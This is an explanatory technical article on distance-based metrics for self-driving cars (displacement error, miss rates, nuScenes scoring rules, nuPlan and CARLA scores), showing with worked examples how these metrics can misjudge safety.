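# Path-deviation and position-error metrics for self-driving cars, and what they miss about safety

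## Routes, paths, trajectories and positions

A self-driving car uses cameras and other sensors to observe the road, and a computer to steer, accelerate and brake. Developers grade the software in large part by measuring distances. One measurement compares the motion the software plans for the next few seconds with the motion a human driver produced, or approved, in the same situation. Another compares the car's estimate of its own position with its true position. Both give results in metres that are easy to compute and rank, but it is harder to tell whether a small distance means safe driving. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that distances from recorded drives are, on their own, limited evidence of safety.

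Engineers call the car under test the ego vehicle, to keep it apart from the other traffic.

### From sensors to steering

Traditionally, a self-driving system is a chain of separate modules. Badue, Guidolini and colleagues (2019) describe a typical one in *Self-Driving Cars*. It begins with localisation, which estimates the car's pose (its position and orientation), usually relative to a map the developers made beforehand. A satellite receiver alone is inadequate in a city, because tall buildings, trees and tunnels interfere with the signal. Localisation modules therefore also use lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light), cameras, wheel sensors and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Many search for the pose at which the sensor data best fit the map. Other modules track the surrounding traffic and recognise signs and traffic lights.

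Planning then goes from coarse to fine. A route planner finds a way through the road network to the destination. A path planner lays out several possible lines on the ground along that route, and a behaviour selector picks one, along with a pose about five seconds ahead and the speed the car should have there. A motion planner works out how to reach that pose smoothly, within the car's physical limits. If there is an obstacle in the way, another module changes the plan, typically by slowing the car down. Finally, the controller converts the plan into commands to the steering wheel, throttle and brakes. Errors in earlier steps carry through to later ones, so even a faultless plan will put the car in the wrong place if it starts from a wrong position estimate.

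An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with a neural network that learns to turn sensor data into a driving output. Early examples output a steering command. PilotNet, from 2016, was trained on human demonstrations and steered a car on real roads using images from a front camera. According to Guan and colleagues, most newer networks output a planned trajectory, which a controller then follows. Many also keep recognisable components. UniAD, from 2023, performs detection, tracking, mapping and prediction within one network, all to support the final plan.

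The move to trajectories made driving systems easier to test. The effect of a steering command depends on the car's speed and controller, so the command is hard to compare with a human driver's. Testers can lay a planned trajectory over a recorded one and measure the gap, whatever kind of system produced the plan.

### Route, path and trajectory

A route is the sequence of roads and turns that leads to a destination, with no exact geometry or timing. A path is the line on the ground the car is to follow, also without timing. A trajectory is a path with times attached, usually a list of the positions the car is to occupy over the next 3 to 8 seconds.

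Badue and colleagues represent a route as a list of map points (x, y) and a path as a list of poses (x, y, θ), where θ is the car's heading. They represent a trajectory as a list of commands, each with a speed, a steering angle and a duration, but note that other forms exist. A list of positions at fixed time intervals is convenient for measuring distance. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo in which the future trajectory has 20 positions, four a second for 5 seconds. The route is a single command (left, right or straight on) that applies at places such as junctions and motorway ramps and carries no information about lane changes or speed.

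Including timing in a comparison makes a large difference to the result. Suppose two cars set off from the same point along the middle of the same lane, one at 10 metres per second and the other at 8. Their paths are identical, but after five seconds their trajectories are 10 metres apart, which is more than two car lengths.

Some researchers deliberately remove timing. In *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) joined a car's recorded positions into a line and sampled it every 2 metres, up to 60 metres ahead, so that slow and fast drives down the same street would yield the same reference. They call the result a driving route, though by the definitions above it is a path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) uses "path planning" for finding a way from origin to destination, which *A Review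 of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls route planning. A reported "path error" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes timing.

### Where the human reference comes from

The reference trajectory is the human-driven or human-approved trajectory that testers compare a plan with. The cheapest source is a recorded drive. A person drives a car full of sensors through a city, and the positions recorded after any given moment serve as the reference for a plan made at that moment. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) published *nuScenes*, a dataset of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, which they picked by hand from 15 hours of driving for their dense traffic, rare objects or difficult manoeuvres. They built it mainly for detecting and tracking objects, but researchers soon used it to score plans as well.

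A recording shows what one driver did on one occasion. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, another driver might have waited, crept forward, or gone, and Guan and colleagues point out that scoring against the log can penalize a valid alternative. The Waymo segments mix manual and autonomous driving, so an earlier version of the kind of system under test produced some of the recorded futures in that dataset.

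People can also mark a reference by hand. The human-annotated nuScenes maps include "baseline routes", the idealised paths a car should take if nothing is in its way. *Ground then Navigate* (2022) used CARLA, a driving simulator. A person clicked on the front-camera image where the car should go to obey a command in ordinary language, and software converted the click into a point on the road and drove the car there. An episode needed about two clicks. The target area was a rectangle of 3 by 4 metres around each click, roughly the size of a car. These references show where a car should go without reflecting one driver's habits, but a drawn line has no times attached, and the nuScenes lines do not account for obstacles.

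The third source is human judgement of model-generated trajectories. For the Waymo dataset, Xu and colleagues had people watch each recording and find the earliest moment at which a critical event, such as an animal on the road, appeared in the camera images. A prediction model then generated up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. Software sorted these by speed, acceleration and lane changes and picked a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The raters chose three, at least one of which had to be appropriate driving, and graded each from 0 to 10 for safety, legality, reaction time, unnecessary braking and efficiency. This yields several references of known quality for the same moment, but it is expensive, and the raters could choose only from trajectories the model had generated.

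### How testers establish the true position

A test of localisation needs the car's true position, or "ground truth", which in practice is a second, more accurate measurement. Researchers usually compute it after the drive by combining data from a satellite receiver, corrections from base stations and data from a high-grade inertial unit. Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) did this in *Boreas Road Trip* for 643 km of driving on nine routes. They added data from a wheel sensor but excluded camera, lidar and radar data. A reference built from lidar data would share some of the lidar's errors, making a lidar-based method look more accurate than it is.

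The quality of such a reference depends on the place. Lisus and colleagues drove each route several times and estimated how closely the reference positions from different drives agreed. On six of the nine routes, the positions agreed to within 0.03 m along each axis. They differed by 0.15 m in a tunnel, 0.40 m in a forest and up to 0.80 m among city buildings.

Satellite outages are a particular problem in dense cities, so Caesar and colleagues instead made a detailed lidar map in advance and matched the car's lidar data to it during the drive, with errors of at most 10 cm. That is much better than 0.80 m, but by the reasoning of Lisus and colleagues, the reference is less independent when someone uses it to test a lidar-based method.

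Other papers grade or check the reference itself. In *GOOSELoc* (2026), an off-road dataset, status codes from the satellite system show whether to expect errors of centimetres or decimetres. *Odyssey* (2025) compared its ground truth with official land-register maps. *An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments* (2026), a study with a handheld device, raises a more basic problem. Satellite positioning normally forms part of the ground truth, so a test cannot fully expose the errors that such positioning introduces. The study surveyed its reference points separately and found that corrected satellite positioning on its own, accurate to centimetres under open sky, was wrong by tens of metres indoors.

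### Directions, and an example car

Engineers describe the direction of an error relative to the car. The longitudinal part lies along the direction of travel, and the lateral part lies across it. The vertical part is height, which matters mostly where roads run above one another and the car has to determine which level it is on. Heading is the compass direction in which the car points. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), a study by engineers at Ford, treats all four separately because each has its own consequences.

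Position data often come in map coordinates, and a small calculation converts them. If the error is eₓ metres east and e_y metres north, and θ is the heading, measured anticlockwise from east, then

longitudinal error = eₓ cos θ + e_y sin θ

lateral error = −eₓ sin θ + e_y cos θ

with positive values meaning forward and to the left. Say the car is heading 30 degrees north of east and its estimated position is 1 m too far east. The estimate is then 0.87 m too far forward and 0.50 m too far to the right.

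Such figures can be compared with the room a car has in its lane. A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a straight lane 3.5 m wide, has (3.5 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.8 m to spare on each side. Both widths are ordinary. The Ford cars and SUVs that Reid and colleagues list range from 1.72 m wide for a subcompact to 2.00 m for a standard SUV, and lanes on American arterial roads are 3.3 to 3.6 m wide.

If this car moves 0.8 m to the left, its side is on the lane line. If it is 0.8 m behind the reference position at 10 metres per second, it is 0.08 seconds late, which doesn't matter on an empty road. The sideways drift caused by a heading error grows with distance. A car that points one degree away from the lane's direction and keeps going straight drifts 0.87 m sideways over 50 m. The 0.80 m of uncertainty that Lisus and colleagues report for their city route is as large as this car's entire margin, so reference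 positions that uncertain could not show whether it had stayed in its lane.

The most common scores measure the size of an error but not its direction, so an error of 0.8 m scores the same in any direction. Displacement error is the straight-line distance between the planned and reference positions at the same moment. Euclidean position error is the straight-line distance in three dimensions between the estimated and true positions.

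### Open loop and closed loop

Testers can evaluate planning software in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, the software produces plans from recorded data and the tester scores them, but no car carries them out. The recording continues the same way whatever the software plans. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives, in simulation or on a road, and has to deal with the results of its own actions.

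*NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for planners, divides closed-loop simulation into non-reactive and reactive kinds. In non-reactive simulation, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, so they may hit it from behind if it brakes earlier than the original driver did. In reactive simulation, a planning model controls the other vehicles, so the realism of the test depends on that model.

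The example car shows how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. Suppose its planner has a slight fault, so that every plan ends up 0.1 m too far left after one second. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the recorded position in the middle of the lane, so the error at one second is always 0.1 m and the score is excellent. In closed loop, the same planner drives the car, with a new plan each second and nothing to pull the car back. After eight seconds the car is 0.8 m off centre and its side is on the line. A real planner also receives images of the lane markings and may well correct itself, but a network trained only on good human driving has had few examples of a car in the wrong place. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found that learned planners did very well in open loop but struggled in closed loop, where a simple rule-based planner did better, possibly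 helped by similar rules controlling the simulated traffic.

Open-loop tests remain popular because they are cheap and repeatable, and nearly all comparisons with a human trajectory are of this kind. A plan can also be far from the reference and still be safe. If a lorry has stopped half across the lane, the safe course may be to cross the line, well over 0.8 m from the centre that an annotator drew. Conversely, if the car's estimate of its own position is 0.5 m off to one side, a plan that matches the reference exactly leaves only 0.3 m to the line. To interpret any of these scores, we need to know when a small distance from the reference means safe driving.

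## Average distance from the human driver's trajectory

The usual way to grade a plan is to measure how far it lies from the human driver's trajectory at several moments and take the mean. Suppose the plan puts the car at (xₜ, yₜ) at time step t, when the human was at (uₜ, vₜ). The displacement error at that step is

dₜ = √[(xₜ − uₜ)² + (yₜ − vₜ)²]

Papers often call this L2 error, because mathematicians call straight-line distance the L2 norm. For a plan with T time steps, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

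ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

FDE = d_T

A benchmark computes these errors for thousands of plans and reports the mean, which can hide rare failures. If 99 plans end exactly where the human did and the hundredth ends 20 metres away, the mean FDE is only 0.2 m. Some benchmarks therefore also count the plans whose error exceeds a threshold.

### A slow plan and a drifting plan

Take the example car again, centred in its lane with 0.8 m to spare on each side. A human drives it at a steady 10 metres per second for 3 seconds. Plan A stays in the middle of the lane but goes 1 metre per second slower. Plan B keeps level with the human but drifts to the left at 0.5 metres per second. Their displacement errors, in metres, are:

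| | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (slower) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| Plan B (drifting) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.875 | 1.50 |

In Plan B, the side of the car crosses the lane line after 1.6 seconds and is 0.7 m into the next lane by the end. Plan A stays in its lane throughout and reaches the human driver's final position a third of a second late. Yet Plan B's error is half of Plan A's on both measures.

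Direction does not affect the score, so a plan that kept to the lane at 9.5 metres per second would score the same as Plan B. A plan that went at 11 metres per second would score the same as Plan A, but it would end 3 m closer to any vehicle in front instead of 3 m further back.

FDE also leaves out any error before the last step. A plan could swing 1.5 m to the left by the halfway point and return to the middle of the lane at 3 seconds. Its errors would be 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0 m, giving an ADE of 0.75 m but an FDE of zero. It would have a better FDE than both of the other plans, even though the car would go 0.7 m over the line on the way.

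### Two scoring rules for one dataset

Most published scores for end-to-end planners come from nuScenes. The planner outputs six positions, half a second apart, and papers report the L2 error at 1, 2 and 3 seconds and the average of the three. nuScenes has no standard planning test, so research groups wrote their own scoring code, and two incompatible rules came into use. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) traces them to the official code of the camera-based planners UniAD, ST-P3 (2022) and VAD (2023).

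In UniAD's code, the L2 error reported for 2 seconds is the error at exactly 2 seconds. In the code of ST-P3 and VAD, it is the mean of the errors at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Under UniAD's rule, Plan A's errors for 1, 2 and 3 seconds are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 m, which average 2.0 m. Under the ST-P3 rule, they are 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 m, which average 1.25 m. A paper could report either average as "average L2", and neither equals the plan's ADE of 1.75 m.

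The ST-P3 rule also gives early errors extra weight, because the error at half a second counts in all three averages and the error at 3 seconds counts in only one. The six steps have weights of 11/36, 11/36, 5/36, 5/36, 2/36 and 2/36, so the first second gets 61% of the weight and the third gets 11%. Plan B is over the lane line at the last three steps, which together get a quarter of the weight.

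The gap is just as wide for real planners. VAD's trajectories score 1.22 m under UniAD's rule and 0.72 m under VAD's own, and ST-P3's score 3.28 m and 2.11 m under the same two rules. Readers who compared the published figures, 0.72 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, would have concluded that VAD was far closer to human driving, although VAD's error is larger than UniAD's when both are scored under UniAD's rule.

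In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) recalculated this comparison one change at a time. Removing the averaging over time raised VAD's error from 0.72 to 1.22 m. Near the end of each recording, fewer than 3 seconds of human driving remain, and UniAD's code counts each missing position as zero error. Applying the same rule to VAD lowered its error to 1.07 m. UniAD, retrained after a bug fix, scored 1.08 m. Finally, they left out the first frame of each recording, where a planner that relies on earlier images has none. The errors fell to 0.91 m for VAD and 0.95 m for UniAD, so VAD's lead was 4 cm, down from the published 31 cm.

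The missing positions affect 900 of the 6,019 validation samples. The validation set has 150 scenes, with two frames a second, and the last six frames of each scene lack a full 3-second future. Some groups drop these samples and score the remaining 5,119. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, cite such inconsistencies as a reason for a benchmark with a single test server that scores everyone's plans with the same code.

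### Planners without cameras

In 2023 two research groups tested how much a good L2 score depends on observing the road. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, by Zhai, Feng and colleagues, describes a planner called AD-MLP that used no camera or lidar data. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A small neural network with two hidden layers turned these into six future positions.

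AD-MLP had an average L2 error of 0.29 m under the ST-P3 rule, compared with 0.37 m for the best version of VAD. UniAD's error under this rule is 0.69 m, though the paper's comparison lists it as 1.03 m, the figure under UniAD's own rule. With only past positions as input, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 m, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m.

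The command contains information about the trajectory that the plan has to match, because it is derived from that trajectory. Zhai and colleagues followed the common practice of setting the command to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than 2 m to that side in the next 3 seconds.

Weng and colleagues also report a more serious leak, in which the released version of AD-MLP had trained on data containing some of the true future positions. They built their own version, which had an ADE of 0.56 m, still well below UniAD's 0.83 m and VAD's 0.78 m on the same test. The main finding still held, although neither UniAD nor VAD received ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate) in this comparison. PARA-Drive, their own camera-based planner, matched AD-MLP without using ego status and reached 0.49 m with it.

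The second group, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, also removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only ego status and the command. They compared it with a rule that continues straight at the current speed and with several versions of VAD. Some versions received blank images instead of camera images, and others received no ego status, either in the final planning stage or in the whole network. They also measured the curb collision rate, which is how often plans touched the edge of the road. All L2 figures here follow the ST-P3 rule.

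| Planner | Average L2 (m) | Curb collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at constant speed | 0.83 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 2.47 |
| VAD with ego status, blank images | 0.46 | 3.71 |
| VAD, ego status only in the image-processing stage | 0.72 | 2.72 |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 3.82 |
| VAD without ego status, blank images | 4.33 | 3.81 |

With blank images, VAD could not detect any objects or lane markings, but its L2 error rose by only 9 cm. Its error was still lower than that of a version with working cameras but no ego status in its planning stage. The error rose far more, to 3.19 m, when Li and colleagues left the images intact but gave the network half the car's actual speed.

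The last two rows show that a network can plan from images. Without ego status, blanking the images more than tripled the error. But on nuScenes, the car's speed and direction offer an easier way to get a low error, and networks learn to rely on them. Even a rule of continuing straight ahead, ignoring bends and other traffic, had an error 42 cm lower than VAD without ego status.

### Mostly straight roads

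This is largely because most of the driving in nuScenes is straight. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of the dataset as straight driving, and the share is higher in the validation set, where 5,309 of the 6,019 samples have the command to go straight, 301 to turn left and 409 to turn right. On a straight road with steady traffic, a car's current motion is a good predictor of where it will be in 3 seconds.

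An average over such data barely changes when performance improves in harder cases. Under its own rule, UniAD has a mean error of 0.98 m on straight samples, 1.27 m on right turns and 1.48 m on left turns. Halving the error on left turns would be a considerable advance, but it would lower the overall mean of 1.03 m by less than 4 cm.

One remedy is to score the turns separately. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) introduced Turning-nuScenes, a subset with 680 samples from 17 scenes. Weng and colleagues used 686 frames in which the command was something other than to keep going forward. On these frames, AD-MLP's ADE rose from 0.56 to 0.94 m. This was still lower than UniAD's 0.99 m and VAD's 1.08 m, even though AD-MLP could not detect other vehicles and these were the scenes where detecting them mattered most. At 3 seconds, 3.6% of AD-MLP's plans overlapped another road user, against 0.7% of UniAD's,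 or roughly 25 plans against 5.

### Curbs and collisions

Li and colleagues introduced the curb collision rate because plans that ran off the road often had low L2 errors. They drew the road boundaries on a grid of 0.1 m cells and checked whether a car following the plan would touch one. Plans that just continued straight had a fairly low L2 error of 0.83 m, but 15.7% of them hit a boundary within 3 seconds.

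Choosing between planners by average L2 error can mean rejecting the one that collides less. Li and colleagues also built BEV-Planner, a simple camera-based network that learns only from recorded trajectories. Training it to recognise the road layout as well raised its L2 error from 0.55 to 0.96 m but cut its curb collision rate from 4.26% to 2.60%. Most of the increase in L2 error came from straight driving, where the error doubled. On turns, it rose only from 0.81 to 0.89 m, and the rate of collisions with other road users fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

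The new measure can also mislead. Cars can drive over some of the boundaries marked on the nuScenes maps, and the human drivers occasionally did. A plan to stay put also scores very well. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned almost no movement, and its curb collision rate halved to 1.23% while its L2 error reached 6.16 m.

Most papers report a collision rate beside the L2 error, which might seem a more direct test of safety. *GPT-Driver* (2023), which presents a planner built from a language model, treats L2 error as a measure of closeness to human driving and the collision rate as a measure of safety. The scoring code places a box the size of the car at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps the recorded position of any other road user.

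Early versions of this check drew the surroundings on a grid with 0.5 m cells, so a narrow gap between two vehicles could disappear. Zhai and colleagues found that the check counted about 2% of the human trajectories in the validation set as collisions, though the human drivers had hit nothing. With 0.6 m cells, the share was 3%. The code also kept the car's box pointing in its original direction throughout a turn. Weng and colleagues found a false collision rate of 0.38% for human driving under UniAD's rules. Turning the box with the car reduced the rate to 0.32%, and 0.1 m cells brought it to zero.

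Evaluators normally discard the moments when the human trajectory appears to collide, so these errors do not simply add to a planner's score. But false collisions occur when the car passes close to something, so discarding those moments removes some of the tightest situations from the test.

Other choices in the evaluation code also change the collision rate. *ActiveAD* (2024) points out that UniAD's code checks only for collisions with vehicles, while ST-P3 and VAD include pedestrians. Li and colleagues note that the usual code averages over time steps, so a plan that hits a car at the last of six steps counts as one sixth of a collision. They count it as a full collision. Zhai and colleagues calculate that the difference between AD-MLP's collision rate of 0.19% and VAD's 0.14% is only two or three samples out of 4,819.

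A planner can also improve its collision rate while getting worse at something the collision check leaves out. UniAD has an optional final step that pushes the plan away from other road users. In tests by Li and colleagues, this step cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Why researchers still report it

Recent papers still report L2 error despite these criticisms. The planner in *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores 0.28 m on nuScenes under the ST-P3 rule and 0.55 m under UniAD's. *ExploreVLA* (2026) likewise gives two figures for one model, 0.44 m and 0.77 m, and Yang et al. (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, print the two sets of results side by side. Reporting both figures clears up the old confusion, but the practice is not universal. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*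 (2026), a survey, lists average L2 errors from 0.26 to 1.8 m for recent models. It specifies the ST-P3 rule for some entries, UniAD's for one, and neither for several.

*WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway roadworks, uses the metric to compare small versions of VAD and UniAD. VAD was closer to the human driver's path by day (0.62 m against 0.74 m), and UniAD was slightly closer at night (0.90 m against 0.94 m). *SV-WAM* (2026) uses the metric to test whether planners can cope with unfamiliar places. It trains them only on a different dataset, then tests them on nuScenes.

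The 2023 experiments changed some research practices. *PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves out ego status to discourage the shortcut, and reports Turning-nuScenes separately. MOVER's main result also comes from a version whose planning stage receives no ego status. However, its image-processing stage still receives data on the car's motion, and in the 2023 tests, adding such data at that stage alone reduced VAD's average error from 1.25 to 0.72 m. "Without ego status" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

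Developers now test their own models by blanking the cameras, but the results are open to interpretation. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) used 240 samples, divided equally between left turns, right turns and straight driving. On left turns, it reports that FDE rose 24%, from 1.135 with normal images to 1.408 with black ones, and concludes that visual evidence strongly informs the planning. VAD's error also rose 24%, from 0.37 to 0.46 m, but Li, Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that the images hardly mattered.

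Other benchmarks no longer measure distance from the human driver's trajectory. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) notes that newer tests leave out near-trivial scenes or use harder manoeuvres, and that planners given only ego status do much worse on them.

L2 error is still worth computing, partly because it takes little compute. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop tests because their efficiency speeds up development, and attributes their misleading results to easy data and the choice of metrics. Weng and colleagues list the faults of such tests but still call them "very informative" when they include turns and checks against the map.

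Real recordings also avoid the errors of a simulator. Li, Yu and colleagues, despite their criticism, note that simulating realistic camera images and driver behaviour remains unsolved, and that complex traffic is hard to recreate. A planner that fails in simulation may have failed because the images looked wrong, whereas recorded data gives it exactly what the cameras captured.

The third advantage is repeatability, since the same plans always get the same L2 error from the same code, while closed-loop results vary from run to run. *BEVLM* (2026) concedes that open-loop scores give limited information about real-world performance, but its closed-loop figures required 50 runs of the test scenarios with different random seeds. MOVER beat a control version by 0.60 points on a 100-point closed-loop driving score, averaged over three training runs. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.47 to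 1.67, so the test could not establish that MOVER was better.

Only the scoring is repeatable. Training the same network again produces slightly different plans and a different L2 error. The nuScenes results for MOVER, for example, include no estimate of the size of this variation, so its developers treat differences of a few millimetres as only an indication of direction. Neighbouring planners in published rankings are often 1 or 2 cm apart, so their order may partly reflect which training run each group happened to report.

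## Tolerance limits around the human path

Many benchmarks set a limit around the human driver's trajectory and count how often plans go beyond it, because the mean error can hide rare failures. The result depends on the size of the limit and on how the benchmark measures distance.

One way is to compare positions at the same moment, as displacement error does. Researchers call a plan that exceeds the limit a miss, and the share of such plans the miss rate. Another way is to ignore timing and measure from each planned position to the nearest point of the human path. This is the cross-track distance:

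cross-track distance = the smallest value of |p − q| over all points q on the path

where p is the planned position. On a straight road, it equals the size of the lateral error. Distance from the assigned route is a much coarser measure, which shows whether the car is on the right road but not where it is in its lane.

The example car shows how much displacement error and cross-track distance can differ. All the plans below start in the middle of a straight lane at 10 metres per second, and the distances are measured after 3 seconds.

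| Plan | Human driver | Displacement error (m) | Cross-track distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: 9 metres per second | Steady 10 metres per second | 3.0 | 0 |
| Plan B: drifts left at 0.5 metres per second | Steady 10 metres per second | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops after 10 m for no reason | Steady 10 metres per second | 20.0 | 0 |
| Runs a red light at 10 metres per second | Stops at the light after 15 m | 15.0 | 0 |

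Cross-track distance ranks Plans A and B correctly because it separates poor steering from lateness. But a car that runs a red light while staying exactly on the path has zero error, if the path continues across the junction. So does a car that stops dead on the path or drives along it the wrong way.

Measuring from the human path to the car, instead of from the car to the path, shows when a car has stopped early. In *Learning Orientation Field for OSM-Guided Autonomous Navigation*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) first steered a ground vehicle around a campus manually and recorded its track. They then let it drive itself and counted how many of the recorded points it came within a set radius of. A vehicle that stopped halfway would cover only about half of them. The count would still not show whether the vehicle had run a red light.

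### Misses in motion forecasting

Miss rates are standard in motion forecasting, the task of predicting where other road users will go. A forecasting model usually outputs several possible trajectories for each road user, and many competitions allow six. In *Argoverse 2* (2023), a large forecasting dataset, a miss means that none of the forecasts ended within 2.0 m of the road user's true position six seconds ahead. A planner should be scored on only one trajectory, because the car can follow only one.

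A 2 m limit gives odd results for the example car, passing Plan B and failing Plan A. The car has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so a plan that ends 1.9 m to the left of the human driver's endpoint passes even though it puts the side of the car 1.1 m over the line. A plan that stops 3 m short of where the human stopped, to leave a pedestrian more room, fails.

Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, rejected a single limit for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They wanted stricter limits for slow road users and for the near future. They also wanted to treat a lateral error, which may mean the wrong lane, differently from a longitudinal one, which means the wrong speed. Their limits form a rectangle twice as long as it is wide:

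| Time ahead | Lateral limit (m) | Longitudinal limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 s | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 s | 3.0 | 6.0 |

These are the limits at high speed. A factor γ reduces them for slower road users, according to the speed v in metres per second at the moment of the forecast:

γ = 0.5 if v is below 1.4

γ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4) if v is between 1.4 and 11

γ = 1 if v is above 11

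At 10 metres per second, γ is 0.95, so the limits at 3 seconds are 0.95 m sideways and 1.90 m lengthways. Plans A and B are now both misses. A plan that is 1.9 m to the left also misses at 3 or 5 seconds, but it passes at 8 seconds, when the sideways limit is 2.84 m. Above 11 metres per second, the 8-second sideways limit is 3 m, so in lanes 3.5 m wide a forecast can count as correct when it puts the car half a metre from the middle of the wrong lane.

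Descriptions of the rule differ on which speed scales the limits. Ettinger and colleagues' formula scales the longitudinal limit by forward speed and the lateral limit by sideways speed. A car following its lane has almost no sideways speed, so its lateral limit at 3 seconds would always be 0.5 m. Two forecasting-model papers, *ModeSeq* (2024) and *The WayHome* (2023), scale both limits by the road user's speed, which gives the 0.95 m limit above. A 0.5 m limit would keep the example car inside its lane, while a 0.95 m limit would let it go 0.15 m over the line.

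Ettinger and colleagues align the rectangle with the road user's heading when the forecast is made, whereas *The WayHome* aligns it with the heading at the moment being predicted. If a car turns 90 degrees between those moments, Ettinger and colleagues' version applies the longer limit to errors across the new lane, so a forecast in the wrong lane is more likely to pass.

Miss rate and average error can rank models differently. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, giving a simple model information about interactions between road users cut its miss rate for pedestrians from 22% to 18%, while its average error rose from 0.73 to 0.74 m. One very bad forecast can raise the average a lot but adds only one miss. This makes the miss rate steadier, but it also means that a forecast 3 m off counts the same as one 30 m off. Waymo's interaction prediction challenge also uses the definition of a miss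 to calculate precision, so the choice of limits affects more than one published score.

### nuPlan's open-loop score

The open-loop challenge in the nuPlan planning benchmark combines a miss limit with average errors. According to the nuPlan documentation, the scoring code takes a new plan each second of a 15-second recorded scenario and measures its distance from the human trajectory at one-second intervals. A plan is a miss if it is ever more than 6 m from that trajectory in the first 3 seconds, 8 m in the first 5, or 16 m in the full 8. The code calculates a miss rate for each period, and the scenario scores zero if any of the three rates is above 30%.

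Otherwise the score depends on four errors: ADE, FDE, and the average and final heading errors (AHE and FHE). Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the formula. Each error becomes a number between 0 and 1:

S = max(0, 1 − error / limit)

The limit is 8 m for the two distances and 0.8 radian, or 46 degrees, for the two headings. The score out of 100 is then

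score = 100 × M × (S_ADE + S_FDE + 2 S_AHE + 2 S_FHE) / 6

where M is 0 if the scenario has too many misses and 1 if it does not. nuPlan's own table describes the four parts as pass or fail, with 1 for an error within the limit and 0 for one beyond it, so a reader who relied on that table would calculate different scores.

Heading has two thirds of the weight, so a plan that points the right way gets at least 67 points unless the miss rule applies. Suppose a plan runs parallel to the human driver's path but 1.9 m to the left, ignoring the time it takes to move over. Both distance parts are 1 − 1.9/8 = 0.76, and the score is 92. At 3.5 m to the left, the plan still scores 85, even though the car is in the middle of the next lane and would collide head-on with any oncoming traffic there.

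Now suppose the planner keeps to the right lane but drives more slowly than the human. If it is 1.6 metres per second slower, it is exactly 8 m behind after 5 seconds, which is within the limit, and it scores about 73. If it is 1.7 metres per second slower, every plan is a miss and the score is zero. A cautious driver in rain could easily be that much slower than another driver.

The 30% rule adds a second jump, because in a scenario with 15 plans, four misses have no direct effect on the score but a fifth reduces it to zero. Dauner and colleagues show a scenario in which two learned planners, GC-PGP and Urban Driver, strayed far enough from the human trajectory to score zero. Their own planner, PDM-Open, stayed close, mainly by following the middle of the lane. It receives the car's recent motion and the lane's centreline but no information about other road users, and it had the best open-loop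 results of the planners they compared.

*NuPlan*, which introduced the benchmark, called L2-based metrics unsuitable for judging long-term planning fairly. The competition still ranked entrants on the mean of one open-loop and two closed-loop scores, so a planner needed a good open-loop score to win.

### Distance from the assigned route

A route limit can be far wider, because it is meant to detect a wrong turn. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules of a public competition in the CARLA simulator, end a run when the car is more than 30 m (over eight lane widths) from its assigned route. The *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* set the same limit.

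No one could mistake 30 m for a safety margin, and CARLA penalises dangerous driving separately. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

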